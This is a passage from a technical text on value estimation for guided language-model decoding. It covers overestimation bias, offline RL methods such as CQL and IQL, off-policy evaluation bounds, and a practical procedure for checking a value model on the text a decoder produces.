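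The inflated estimate then enters the target for the prefix before it, and the next maximum adds a further error. With ε = 0.01 and 50,000 tokens, each step adds 0.01 × 49,999/50,001 on average, or just under 0.01, so 100 undiscounted steps add almost 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a prefix with no chance of success 100 tokens before the end would look almost certain to succeed, even though no step added more than 0.01. Under the same assumptions, averaging over next tokens instead of taking the maximum would add no expected error.

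This is an extreme case, mainly because it treats all 50,000 tokens as equally good. Thrun and Schwartz point out that the inflation disappears when the gap in value between the best and second-best actions is too large for the errors to reverse their order. In text, most tokens are nonsense at any given point. If only two tokens have similar values at each step, the total inflation over 100 steps is 0.33. If two tokens are that close at only one step in ten, it is 0.03. However, ties may be more common under Q-learning than the prefix values suggest, since the best continuations of good and bad tokens may have similar rewards.

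The calculation above also assumes independent errors, but a network's errors for different extensions of one prefix probably have a large shared part, which moves all the estimates together and does not affect which one is highest. Some inflation can occur even without independence. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that if the errors of m equally good actions sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). With errors of the size used above, this guarantees inflation of only 0.0026 over 100 steps. The calculation also draws a new error at every step and sets no upper limit on the estimates, whereas a value model with outputs between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1.

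Assuming a uniform distribution, by contrast, makes the largest error smaller. If the errors were normally distributed with the same variance, the largest of 50,000 would average about 0.024.

Thrun and Schwartz tested their theory on a simulated robot with five movement actions and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more.

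Inflated values would bias a decoder towards extending a response rather than finishing it, because the inflation builds up over the remaining tokens. If each step adds the same amount, a prefix 100 tokens from the end gains five times as much as one 20 tokens from the end. Inflation that raised every value equally would not harm the decoder's choices.

Bootstrapped soft values lie between the two extremes. Their target is β log Σ p(z) exp(V(prefix + z)/β), which gives more weight to high estimates and therefore to positive errors. If the base model spreads its probability over many equally good tokens whose estimates have the same uniform errors, the values inflate over 100 steps by about 0.017 for β = 0.1 and 0.16 for β = 0.01.

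### Separating the choice from the estimate

Random outcomes can cause the same bias even without a neural network. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) had a learner choose between 170 roulette bets and walking away. Almost every $1 bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the right choice is to walk away. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at $22.63 to $22.67. A learning rate that declined more slowly reduced this to about $9.60. The learner had tried every bet many times, so optimism about untested options does not explain the high values.

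Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, trained on separate experiences. To update A, it selects the next action with the highest estimate in A, but uses B's estimate as the value of that action. The selected action tends to be overrated in A, but B's error for it is independent of the selection and averages zero. The expected target is therefore the true value of the selected action, which is at most that of the best action. If two tokens are worth 0.5 and 0.4, and the worse one is selected 20% of the time, the target averages 0.48, below the best token's value of 0.5.

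The 2015 paper applied this idea to DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. DQN takes its targets from an older copy of itself, the target network, which is refreshed periodically. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the target network supplies its value. To measure overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the average estimate during play with the discounted reward the trained agent then collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual reward, and the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. In two games, DQN's scores fell when its estimates began to explode. However, Double DQN scored only 21% on Centipede, compared with 63% for DQN.

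Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that Double DQN's remedy did little to reduce overestimation in simulated robot control. In actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) learns to choose actions that another (the critic) rates highly. The actor changes slowly, so the current critic and its older copy are too similar to act as separate estimators. Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes, using two simulated walking robots. The standard method clearly overestimated returns, and adding Double DQN's target left the overestimation at a similar level. Using two critics, each with its own actor, reduced the overestimation but did not remove it.

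Fujimoto and colleagues' method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates for the actor's chosen action. This greatly reduced overestimation. It can also make values too low, but they consider this much less harmful, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error.

With a large vocabulary, it matters whether the developer chooses the token before or after taking the lower of two critics' estimates. In the earlier example of 50,000 equally good tokens, if the critics' errors are independent, the inflation almost disappears when one critic chooses the token and the target is the lower of the two estimates for it. If the developer instead takes the lower estimate for every token and then the maximum of those, each step still adds 0.0099, because both critics will overrate some of the 50,000 tokens.

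Neither order helps with errors that the critics share. Fujimoto and colleagues note that their critics are not fully independent, because they learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. Two value models that start from the same language model and train on the same responses probably share even more of their errors.

### Divergence without a maximum

Bootstrapped values can grow without limit even when the target contains no maximum. This can happen when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation (a model that generalises between states, unlike a table) and off-policy data (data generated by a different policy). Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

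In a simple example, prefix 1 always leads to prefix 2, after which the response ends with a reward of 0. The value model has a single weight w and estimates the value of prefix 1 as w and that of prefix 2 as 2w, so the correct weight is 0. If the training data contain only prefix 1, its target is 2w and its TD error is 2w − w = w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.1. A weight that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.26 after ten updates and 11.7 after 50.

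Every update raises the estimate for prefix 1 and, through the shared weight, raises its target by twice as much. Data from the policy itself would prevent this, because prefix 2 would appear as often as prefix 1. The target for prefix 2 is 0, and an update towards it multiplies w by 0.6, so one update on each prefix shrinks w by about a third. *Reinforcement Learning* traces such failures to the lack of a fixed objective, since the network's own estimates supply the targets and each update can move the target further from the estimate.

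In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) discuss a similar example and then test how often the problem arises in practice. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Given the rewards and discount factor, no true value could exceed 100, so they counted any run with a larger estimate as "soft divergence".

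No run diverged to infinity, but 61% of the Q-learning runs diverged softly. Many estimates grew past a million and later returned to plausible levels. The rate fell to 33% when an older copy of the network chose the action and the current network supplied its value. It was about 10% with double Q-learning, in which the current network chose the action and the older copy supplied the value. Overestimation and the feedback from a network to its own targets therefore both seem to have contributed.

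Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs with one-step targets and in 21% with ten-step targets, which rely less on bootstrapping. Replaying surprising experiences more often, which moves the training data further from the agent's actual behaviour, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Larger networks diverged softly more often but also produced the best scores. Agents with unrealistic value estimates generally played worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the ranking of actions was still roughly right.

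These experiments used small networks and short training runs, so the percentages can't be applied to a modern language model. The mechanism could still affect a value model whose output is limited to between 0 and 1, where estimates would get stuck near one of the limits.

### Values for tokens the data never contained

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset and cannot try its own choices. Training a value model on stored responses has the same limitation.

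In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested a standard robot-control algorithm under these conditions. Their three datasets were a million steps of deliberately varied behaviour, the experience another agent gathered while learning, and a million steps from a trained expert. With the second dataset, both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions in the simulator. The other, the offline agent, performed much worse in every trial. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

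Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error. The target uses the value of an action that is rare or absent in the data, so the network has to estimate that value from similar cases it has seen. The estimate can be too high or too low, but maximisation selects the high ones. An agent that collects its own data will try an overrated action, get a worse result than it predicted and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the error stays and spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

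The gap in the data is especially wide for text because most long prefixes occur only once, each followed by a single observed token. A maximum over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens then compares one estimate that the data directly support with 49,999 that depend on generalisation.

The same paper introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the dataset and chooses the highest-valued action that this model proposes. For text that the base model wrote, the base model can make the proposals. This restricts the maximum to plausible tokens, although the value model may still overrate some of them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from one policy, the offline methods of the time failed to outperform that policy.

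### Penalties and expectiles

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deals with unsupported estimates by lowering them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. In the notation for text, their most common form of the loss is

α × [log Σ exp(Q(prefix, z)) − Q(prefix, data token)] + ½ × (Q(prefix, data token) − target)²,

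where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, the data token is the one that follows the prefix in the dataset, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is large if any token has a high estimate, so minimising it pushes down the highest estimates most. Suppose the data token is X, with Y and Z unseen. At the estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the penalty pushes Z down with a force of 0.46α and Y with 0.31α, and pushes X up with 0.77α. The squared error holds X near its target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as an anchor, which leaves the penalty to act mostly on actions outside the data.

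Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a closely related penalty, a large enough α keeps the policy's average estimated value at or below its true value in every state in the dataset. The guarantee does not cover individual actions, and the estimates for common actions may still be too high.

The size of α is hard to choose for text. The expression in square brackets is a language model's ordinary training loss, with Q in place of the model's score for each token. To give the data token a probability of one half against 49,999 alternatives with equal Q, its Q would have to be higher than theirs by ln 49,999, or about 10.8. Accurate values can't differ by that much if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A strong penalty would therefore make Q measure how common a token is and predict the reward less accurately.

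Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking about unseen actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a value V for each state as well as Q for each action. With u = Q(prefix, data token) − V(prefix), the loss for V is

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u²,

where 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, this is proportional to the ordinary squared error, and V becomes the average of Q over the data. At τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is below Q as when it is above, so V settles well above the average. The result is called an expectile. Q then learns from V at the next state by ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the maximum over actions that occur in the data.

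The next table applies these targets to X, Y and Z, assuming the data contain them in the base model's proportions. As in the earlier example, Z has an estimated value of 0.9 but a true value of 0.1.

| Target | With Z at 0.9 | With Z at 0.1 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Soft value, β = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
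| Expectile, τ = 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The closer the target is to the maximum, the more of Z's error it includes. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical setting, which is close to the average. In an ablation of IQL, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile reduced the total score by 16.2%.

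If a prefix occurs only once in the data, the expectile is over a single Q value, and the loss for that prefix alone is smallest when V equals that value. Any optimism about other tokens has to come from the network generalising between similar prefixes. Kostrikov and colleagues designed IQL partly to combine good parts of different trajectories, which in text also depends on generalisation.

Keeping V and Q separate avoids crediting an action for a lucky random event that followed it, as an upper expectile taken directly over outcomes would. Adding a token to a prefix involves no such randomness, but a conversation does, because the model does not control the user's next message.

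Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the two methods for text. It trains Q and V as extra outputs of a language model, using IQL's expectile loss and a CQL penalty. To generate text, it multiplies a language model's probability for each token by exp(λ(Q − V)) and rescales the results to sum to one. V is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels, leaving the tokenwise rule of controlled decoding with Q in the exponent. The CQL penalty is useful because the decoder evaluates the whole vocabulary at every step, including unseen tokens that the expectile loss never evaluates.

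*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extends Thrun and Schwartz's argument about overestimation to beam search in language models. It also cites a 2025 finding by Luo and colleagues that the Q-functions a language model implicitly learns in fine-tuning are over-optimistic and make beam search worse.

### What averaging under the base model leaves

CD-Q, the bootstrapped version of controlled decoding, has no maximum in its target, so it avoids the bias that Thrun and Schwartz described and that double estimators are meant to correct. An unsupported estimate also distorts the target less, because it is weighted by the base model's probability for that token. If a token has a probability of 0.001 and a true value of 0, but the value model estimates 1, the average rises by 0.001, whereas a maximum would rise to 1.

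Extrapolation error remains when CD-Q trains on text that the base model did not write. Suppose that after some prefix, the base model puts 70% of its probability on tokens that never follow similar prefixes in the data. If the estimates for those tokens are too high by 0.2, the target is too high by 0.14, and more passes over the same data will not correct it. A developer with access to the base model can sample the missing continuations and score them, which a robot learning offline cannot do.

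Divergence also remains possible. In the single-weight example, the base model always continues from prefix 1 to prefix 2, so the target was already an exact base-model average. The weight still grew because prefix 2 was missing from the data. Training on the base model's own responses removes that cause. Mudgal and colleagues suggest that later improvements to DQN could also improve CD-Q. Based on the Atari results, the natural candidates are computing targets with an older copy of the value model and using longer multi-step targets. However, longer targets suit only text that the base model wrote, because they depend more on the choices of whoever wrote the text.

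Small errors can add up even when training is stable. In the TD3 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues show that a bootstrapped estimate differs from the expected return by the sum of the errors that training leaves at later steps. Errors of opposite sign cancel over many tokens, but a consistent bias does not. If every estimate is 0.002 above its own target, a prefix 100 tokens from the end is overvalued by 0.2, even though the squared error at each step is only 0.000004.

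A rare token's estimate can also stay wrong simply because training seldom corrects it directly. A token with a probability of 0.001 hardly affects the target for the prefix before it, and its own estimate gets a direct correction only when the token appears in the training text. In base-model responses, it appears about once in every thousand visits to the prefix. If its estimate is too high, a decoder that favours high estimates will write the token more often than the base model does.

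## Checking value estimates on the text that guided decoding produces

Developers usually test a value model on held-out responses from the same source as its training data, often the base model. Low error on these responses means the estimates are accurate for text the base model often produces. Guided decoding produces different text, and the value model's own scores determine the differences.

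Suppose the base model writes confident and hedged blocks equally often, and the value model always scores the confident ones higher. Blockwise best-of-4 keeps a confident block unless all four candidates are hedged, so it keeps one 94% of the time. The base model writes ten confident blocks in a row in one response out of 1,024, while the decoder does so in 52% of responses. If the value model overestimates these ten-block confident prefixes by 0.5 and gets all others right, its root-mean-square error after ten blocks is 0.016 on base-model text and 0.36 on guided text. A test set of 1,000 base-model responses would contain about one of the overestimated prefixes.

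### How much the error can grow

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model reaches prefix x after a given number of blocks, g(x) the same probability for the guided decoder, and e(x) the error of the estimate for x. Then

Σ g(x) e(x)² = Σ p(x) × [g(x)/p(x)] × e(x)² ≤ C × Σ p(x) e(x)²,

where C is the largest value of the density ratio g(x)/p(x). The mean squared error under the decoder is therefore at most C times the mean squared error under the base model. If the training text came from somewhere else, p stands for that source. A prefix that the decoder can reach but the training source cannot makes C infinite.

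In blockwise best-of-K, the decoder can keep a particular block only if at least one of its K draws produces that block, which happens with probability at most K times the block's base-model probability. C is therefore at most K for one block and K^H for H blocks. With K = 4 and ten blocks, this bound is 4^10, or 1,048,576. For the bound to guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 on guided text, the error on base-model text must be about 0.0001 or lower.

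The KL divergence makes the shift from the base model look much smaller. The formula of Mudgal and colleagues limits it to at most 10 × (log 4 − 3/4), or about 6.4 nats. It is the average log density ratio over guided text, and a log ratio of 6.4 corresponds to a ratio of about 580. If no two candidates tie, a block that outscores a fraction u of base-model blocks has a ratio of 4u³, so a response's ratio gets close to a million only when all ten blocks are near the very top. Only about 0.15% of guided responses have ratios above 100,000. But the ratio rises with the estimated value, so prefixes with large overestimates tend to have high ratios.

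Tokenwise guidance can move just as far from the base model. In the earlier example with tokens X, Y and Z, λ = 10 raises the probability of Z from 0.10 to 0.94, a ratio of 9.4 for a single token. With exact soft values, the factors for successive tokens largely cancel, and the ratio for a whole response is exp((reward − V_soft(prompt))/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, this is at most exp(1/β), or 22,026 at β = 0.1, however long the response is. Learned estimates generally don't satisfy the identity that makes the factors cancel, so their ratios can keep growing with length.

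The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the error is where the density ratio is highest. But a network that generalises well may be just as accurate on guided text as on base-model text. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) allows for this with a coefficient that compares the mean squared Bellman error under the two distributions, taking the worst case over all the value functions the model can represent. If the errors are equally large on both kinds of text, the coefficient is 1, even where the density ratio is a million. But a developer can't compute this worst case for a large network, and still has to measure the error on guided text to find out whether the network generalises.

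### Estimating the decoder's reward without running it

Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's performance from data that another policy generated. The simplest method is importance sampling, which multiplies the reward of each base-model response by its density ratio and averages the results. The average is correct in expectation but very noisy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an error bound proportional to √(A^H/n), where A is the largest ratio for a single action, H is the number of actions in a response, and n is the number of responses. They call the exponential growth in H the curse of horizon.

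For ten blocks of best-of-4, the actual variance is lower than this bound suggests, because the average density ratio over guided text is (16/7)^10, or about 3,900. Still, if almost every guided response earns a reward of 1, getting a standard error of 0.1 takes about 390,000 base-model responses, even if the ratios are known exactly. Running the decoder 25 times gives the same precision or better.

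Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying the ratios. It learns the values of the policy under evaluation through a series of regressions, starting at the end of the response. The first regression predicts the final reward from prefixes that are one block short of complete. Each later regression moves back one block and predicts the previous regression's estimate for the next prefix, averaged over the blocks that the guided decoder would write. Jiang and Xie call this the theoretical prototype of the TD methods used in practice.

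Let ε be the root-mean-square regression error at each stage, measured on the training distribution. As in other bootstrapping, the errors of later stages add up, here along the text that the decoder writes. Applying the change of measure at each of the H stages gives

|estimated value − true value| ≤ H × √C × ε.

In reinforcement learning, C is called the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often the data contain it. For ten blocks and C = 4^10, the factor in front of ε is 10,240. Using each stage's own largest ratio, which is 4^t after t blocks, reduces the factor to 1,023.

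Rawat gives a bound for fitted methods in problems with a discount factor γ. It includes a term γ^K that shrinks with the number of iterations K, a term that falls as 1/√N with the number of samples N, and the approximation error times (1−γ)^−2. Since the horizon, or the number of steps that matter, is roughly 1/(1−γ), the approximation error's contribution grows with the square of the horizon. A higher concentrability coefficient worsens the bound. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), the number of samples needed for fitted Q-evaluation increases with the value model's capacity and grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the target error. The guarantee has an extra error term if the model cannot represent its own regression targets.

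### When a good value model is not enough

That last condition, called Bellman completeness, requires the model to be able to represent the true values and also every target that its imperfect estimates produce during training. A more flexible model does not necessarily satisfy it, because each function added to the set the model can represent also adds a possible target, which may lie outside that set.

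Without completeness, small errors can multiply. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies a case that looks favourable, in which the value of every policy is an exact linear function of d known features and the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. For a single step, ordinary regression then needs a number of samples that is polynomial in d. For H steps, the paper proves that any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples in the worst case to estimate a policy's value within a constant error. With ten features and ten steps, (d/2)^H is almost ten million. Covering the feature space evenly does not limit the density ratio, so the policy can concentrate on feature combinations that amplify the error of the previous regression.

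Bounding the density ratio is not enough either. In 2021, Dylan Foster and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the number of samples a learner needs can grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even when the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for any given policy. Their construction fills the dataset with states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations. Base-model responses contain no unreachable prefixes, but a second theorem covers data from actual policies. In that setting, the required number of samples grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the horizon.

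Complete responses help because they show how early and late steps are connected. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025) assume complete trajectories from a known policy, concentrability bounded by C, and values that are linear in known features for every policy. With H steps and d features, their method needs about C⁵H⁷d³/ε² trajectories for an error of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Base-model responses meet the conditions on how the data were gathered, since they are complete trajectories with known token probabilities. However, at C = 4^10, the factor C⁵ alone exceeds 10^30.

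All these lower bounds describe worst cases for a learner that cannot collect new data. They show that representing the values well and covering the features well don't guarantee success, but they don't show that a typical value model fails on guided text. Unlike that learner, a developer who can run the decoder can collect new data.

### Why a token tree keeps the full ratio

In many reinforcement learning problems, the concentrability coefficient is small because different histories lead to the same state. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state, two actions, and data collected by choosing actions at random. If the policy being evaluated always picks the first action, its action sequence over ten steps has a density ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. But every sequence passes through the same state, where the ratio for the first action is only 2.

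Methods based on marginal importance weights use this smaller ratio, weighting each state and action by how often the new policy visits it relative to the data, whatever route led there. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) applies such weights inside the regressions to reduce the dependence on completeness, but errors in the estimated weights then affect the result.

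These weights don't help with text, where exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. The probability of visiting the prefix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and therefore

g(prefix)/p(prefix) = product of g(token | earlier text)/p(token | earlier text) over all its tokens.

Only one route leads to each prefix, so the marginal weight is the full product. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, also note that the two kinds of coverage are equivalent for language models. A developer could merge prefixes, for example by keeping only the latest equation in a solution. The smaller ratio would then be valid only if the discarded text did not affect how the response continues or its reward.

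The same structure limits a result on training labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare process supervision, which gives a reward for each step, with outcome supervision, which gives only the total. Their method fits a model of step rewards so that the predicted total matches the observed one. For any policy, the error in its estimated reward is at most on the order of

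H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ)/n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward models, n is the number of responses and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C is the ratio for single states and actions, the same quantity that matters under process supervision. They conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, apart from factors polynomial in the horizon.

This is surprising, because errors of opposite sign could cancel in the total on the training data but not under a new policy. Shared states prevent this when many routes lead into and out of each state, because the data then combine different beginnings with different endings. The errors in the total can stay small across all these combinations only if the errors in each part barely vary. In a token tree, only one route leads to each prefix, so this mixing doesn't happen. The theorem still holds, but C is now the ratio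 for the whole response, as Jia and colleagues point out in their discussion of token-level training. Outcome labels are no worse than step rewards in this respect, but neither removes the exponential factor.

Jia and colleagues also compare two ways of using learned values as step rewards. They prove that maximising the sum of the changes in value from step to step gives the same best policy as the original reward, while maximising the sum of the values themselves can lose at least a third of the maximum reward. Suppose one three-step response has a value of 0.6 after every step and earns a reward of 0.6, while another has values of 0.1, 0.1 and 1 and earns 1. The values add up to 1.8 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so maximising their sum selects the worse response. The changes in value add up to the final reward minus the prompt's value, which ranks the two correctly. This fault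 affects only decoders that add up values along the response, so blockwise best-of-K avoids it by using only the latest estimate.

### Error measures that give no guarantee

Even a very small average error may leave a decoder without the information it needs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that small error under three natural measures does not guarantee efficient sampling from the optimal distribution for the whole-response objective. Their counterexamples hide a sequence of tokens in a tree with two choices at each step. The numbers below are for responses of 40 tokens.

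The first measure is the average relative error under the base model, computed on the average of exp(reward/β) instead of its logarithm. In the counterexample, only responses that begin with 20 zeros have any weight, and one secret ending has about as much weight as all the others combined. The value model is correct for the first 20 tokens but doesn't distinguish between endings after that. Averaged over base-model text, its estimates are off by a factor of only about 1.000001, because the base model almost never generates 20 zeros followed by the start of the secret. But the optimal distribution produces the secret response at least half the time. A sampler that uses only the base model and these estimates has no information about the secret, so for some secrets it produces that response at most once in a million attempts.

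An additive error bound is not enough to guide decoding, even if it holds for every prefix. Suppose only one response out of 2^40 is correct. The true values of the early prefixes on its path are then tiny, so a value model that estimates zero for the first 20 tokens and is exact after that is never wrong by more than one in a million. But a decoder gets no estimate above zero until it has chosen about 20 correct tokens by chance, which takes on the order of a million attempts.

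An absolute error of 0.01 can thus be harmless on a problem that the base model solves half the time but disastrous on one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an additive bound becomes useful if the error at every prefix is at most a fraction ε of the prompt's value. A developer who knows the prompt's value can then add ε times that value to every estimate, so that no promising prefix gets a score of zero. The corrected estimates satisfy a condition under which the researchers prove guarantees for a sampler that can erase tokens.

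The counterexample for the mean squared error of the soft value is the most relevant to guided decoding. The base model almost never writes 0 as its first token, but the optimal distribution does so half the time and then nearly always follows a secret sequence. After a first 0, the value model gives every continuation the soft value of the secret one. The average error is small under both distributions because the base model rarely starts with 0 and the optimal distribution rarely leaves the secret sequence. With 40 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.004 under either distribution. But because the estimates are the same for every continuation, for some secret sequence the sampler writes it with probability at most 2^−39, compared with nearly one half under the optimal distribution.

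The errors are on wrong tokens that rarely appear in either base-model or ideal text, but a decoder that follows the estimates does choose them. Testing on excellent responses, such as those of a stronger model, would therefore also miss the errors. These counterexamples are extreme, since real value models rarely have to handle a secret with no hint in the text. But they show that a low average error on either base-model or ideal text is not enough to certify a decoder.

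### Whether estimates move in the right direction

A value model can also have a low average error and still miss the steps that change the outcome. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for PPO critics in *TPPO*. At each of five points while training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts. They marked nine anchors in every response, at 10%, 20%, ..., 90% of its length, and sampled 128 completions from each. They checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction between neighbouring anchors as the observed success rate of the completions.

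The critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the success rate in 50.34% of cases at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, while guessing would score about 50%. In one response, the step from a correct equation to the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the success rate by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Sampling noise explains part of the low agreement. With 128 completions per anchor, the difference between two success rates near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.06, so even a perfect critic would sometimes appear to predict the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only changes larger than one standard error. With a frozen language model, the standard critic scored 51.2% on these larger changes, compared with 50.5% on all nonzero changes. This suggests that noise in the observed rates and changes in the language model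 are unlikely to be the main causes.

*TPPO* also introduces a different critic, which adds up one learned number per token and converts the total into a probability. With the frozen model, it got the direction right for 53.9% of the filtered changes, which is a measurable improvement but still means it was wrong nearly half the time.

The anchors lie along a single response, so these results do not directly measure how well a critic guides decoding. A blockwise decoder compares sibling candidates, which extend the same prefix. A critic whose estimates all drift downwards as responses get longer would do badly on the anchor test but could still rank siblings correctly. A critic could also track how value changes along one response and still misjudge other continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues did compare siblings, and PPO critics were similarly weak there. A value model trained specifically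 for decoding may do better on either test.

### A procedure for checking a decoder

Since the bounds are so loose, the practical way to check a value model is to run the decoder and see how its prefixes turn out. The following procedure borrows the fresh completions from *TPPO* but applies them to guided text:

1. Take about 420 prompts that the value model has not seen. Choose a block number at random for each prompt before generating anything, since choosing afterwards would favour long responses.
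2. Run the decoder on each prompt with the settings intended for use, and cut the response after the chosen block. Do the same with the base model as a control. Replace prompts whose responses end too early.
3. Record the value model's estimate for every prefix.
4. Have the base model write two fresh completions of each prefix, and score them with the final reward. The average estimate minus the average reward is the overestimation.
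5. Have the decoder write two completions of each guided prefix as well. The part of the original response after the cut can serve as one of them.

Base completions test whether the model estimates the prefix value correctly. Guided completions measure the reward the decoder obtains from that point, which can differ from the prefix value even when every estimate is exact. For a model trained on soft values, step 4 should instead compare exp(estimate/β) with the average of exp(reward/β). When β is small, this average depends mostly on a few high rewards, so estimating it takes many more completions.

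With N prefixes and n completions each, the standard error of the overestimation is

√((s² + v/n)/N),

where s is the standard deviation of the estimation error across prefixes and v is the average variance of the rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, v is at most 0.25. If s is 0.2, then 420 prefixes with two completions each give a standard error of 0.02. More completions per prefix add little. With 128 each, as in *TPPO*, reaching the same standard error would still take about 105 prefixes and more than 13,000 completions.

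Two completions are also enough to estimate the squared error without bias. If their rewards are R₁ and R₂, the product (estimate − R₁) × (estimate − R₂) equals the estimate's squared error in expectation, because the noise in the two rewards is independent. Squaring the difference between the estimate and a single reward would, on average, overstate the squared error by the reward's variance.

With 500-token responses and best-of-4 blocks, the whole check requires generating about 1.8 million tokens. At the earlier speed of 5,000 tokens per second, this takes about six minutes, plus the time to run the value model.

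Suppose the control prefixes have an average estimate of 0.41 and an average reward of 0.40, while the guided prefixes have an average estimate of 0.80 and an average reward of 0.60 when the base model completes them. The value model's estimates are accurate on base-model text but too high by 0.20 on guided text, a gap of ten standard errors. Guidance has still helped, because the guided prefixes lead to higher reward than the control prefixes. If guided completions of the same prefixes had an average reward of only 0.50, further guidance would lower the reward, and the decoder should switch to the base model at that point.

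Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, so it helps to group the prefixes by estimated value and repeat the comparison in each group. A group of 50 prefixes has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to detect serious errors in the highest estimates.

The checks so far don't test whether the decoder chooses well between candidates at the same decision. To test this, the developer can save all K candidates at one decision per response, then use the base model to complete the kept candidate once and a randomly chosen candidate once. The average difference in reward measures the true gain from one guided choice. The value model's prediction of that gain is the kept candidate's estimate minus the average estimate of all K. About 1,250 decisions give a standard error of 0.02 or less for the measured gain. Ranking the candidates at a single decision takes far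 more completions per decision. Detecting a gap of 0.1 between two candidates at two standard errors takes about 200 completions of each.

The unit of sampling should be the prompt. Wang and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling responses while keeping the 64 prompts fixed, so the intervals do not account for variation between prompts. Sampling one response per prompt, as in the procedure above, avoids this problem. The prompts also have to resemble those in actual use.

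Detecting rare failures requires larger samples. If none of 420 guided responses is unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a failure. The developer has to repeat the check after increasing K or λ, shortening the blocks or retraining the value model, because each of these changes which prefixes the decoder reaches.

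## What happens when the decoder picks the highest-scored candidate

The prefixes that a guided decoder keeps may have scores well above the rewards their completions receive. Some of this gap arises whenever a decoder keeps the highest of several noisy scores, and it can appear even when the decoder has chosen well. Looking at a single decision helps show when the choice itself is bad.

### The optimizer's curse

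Suppose a blockwise decoder compares K blocks that all have a true value of 0.5, and each block's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A randomly chosen block's score averages 0.5, but the highest score averages 0.5 + 0.1 × m(K), where m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Since m(4) ≈ 1.03 and m(16) ≈ 1.77, the highest score is too high on average by about 0.10 with four blocks and 0.18 with 16.

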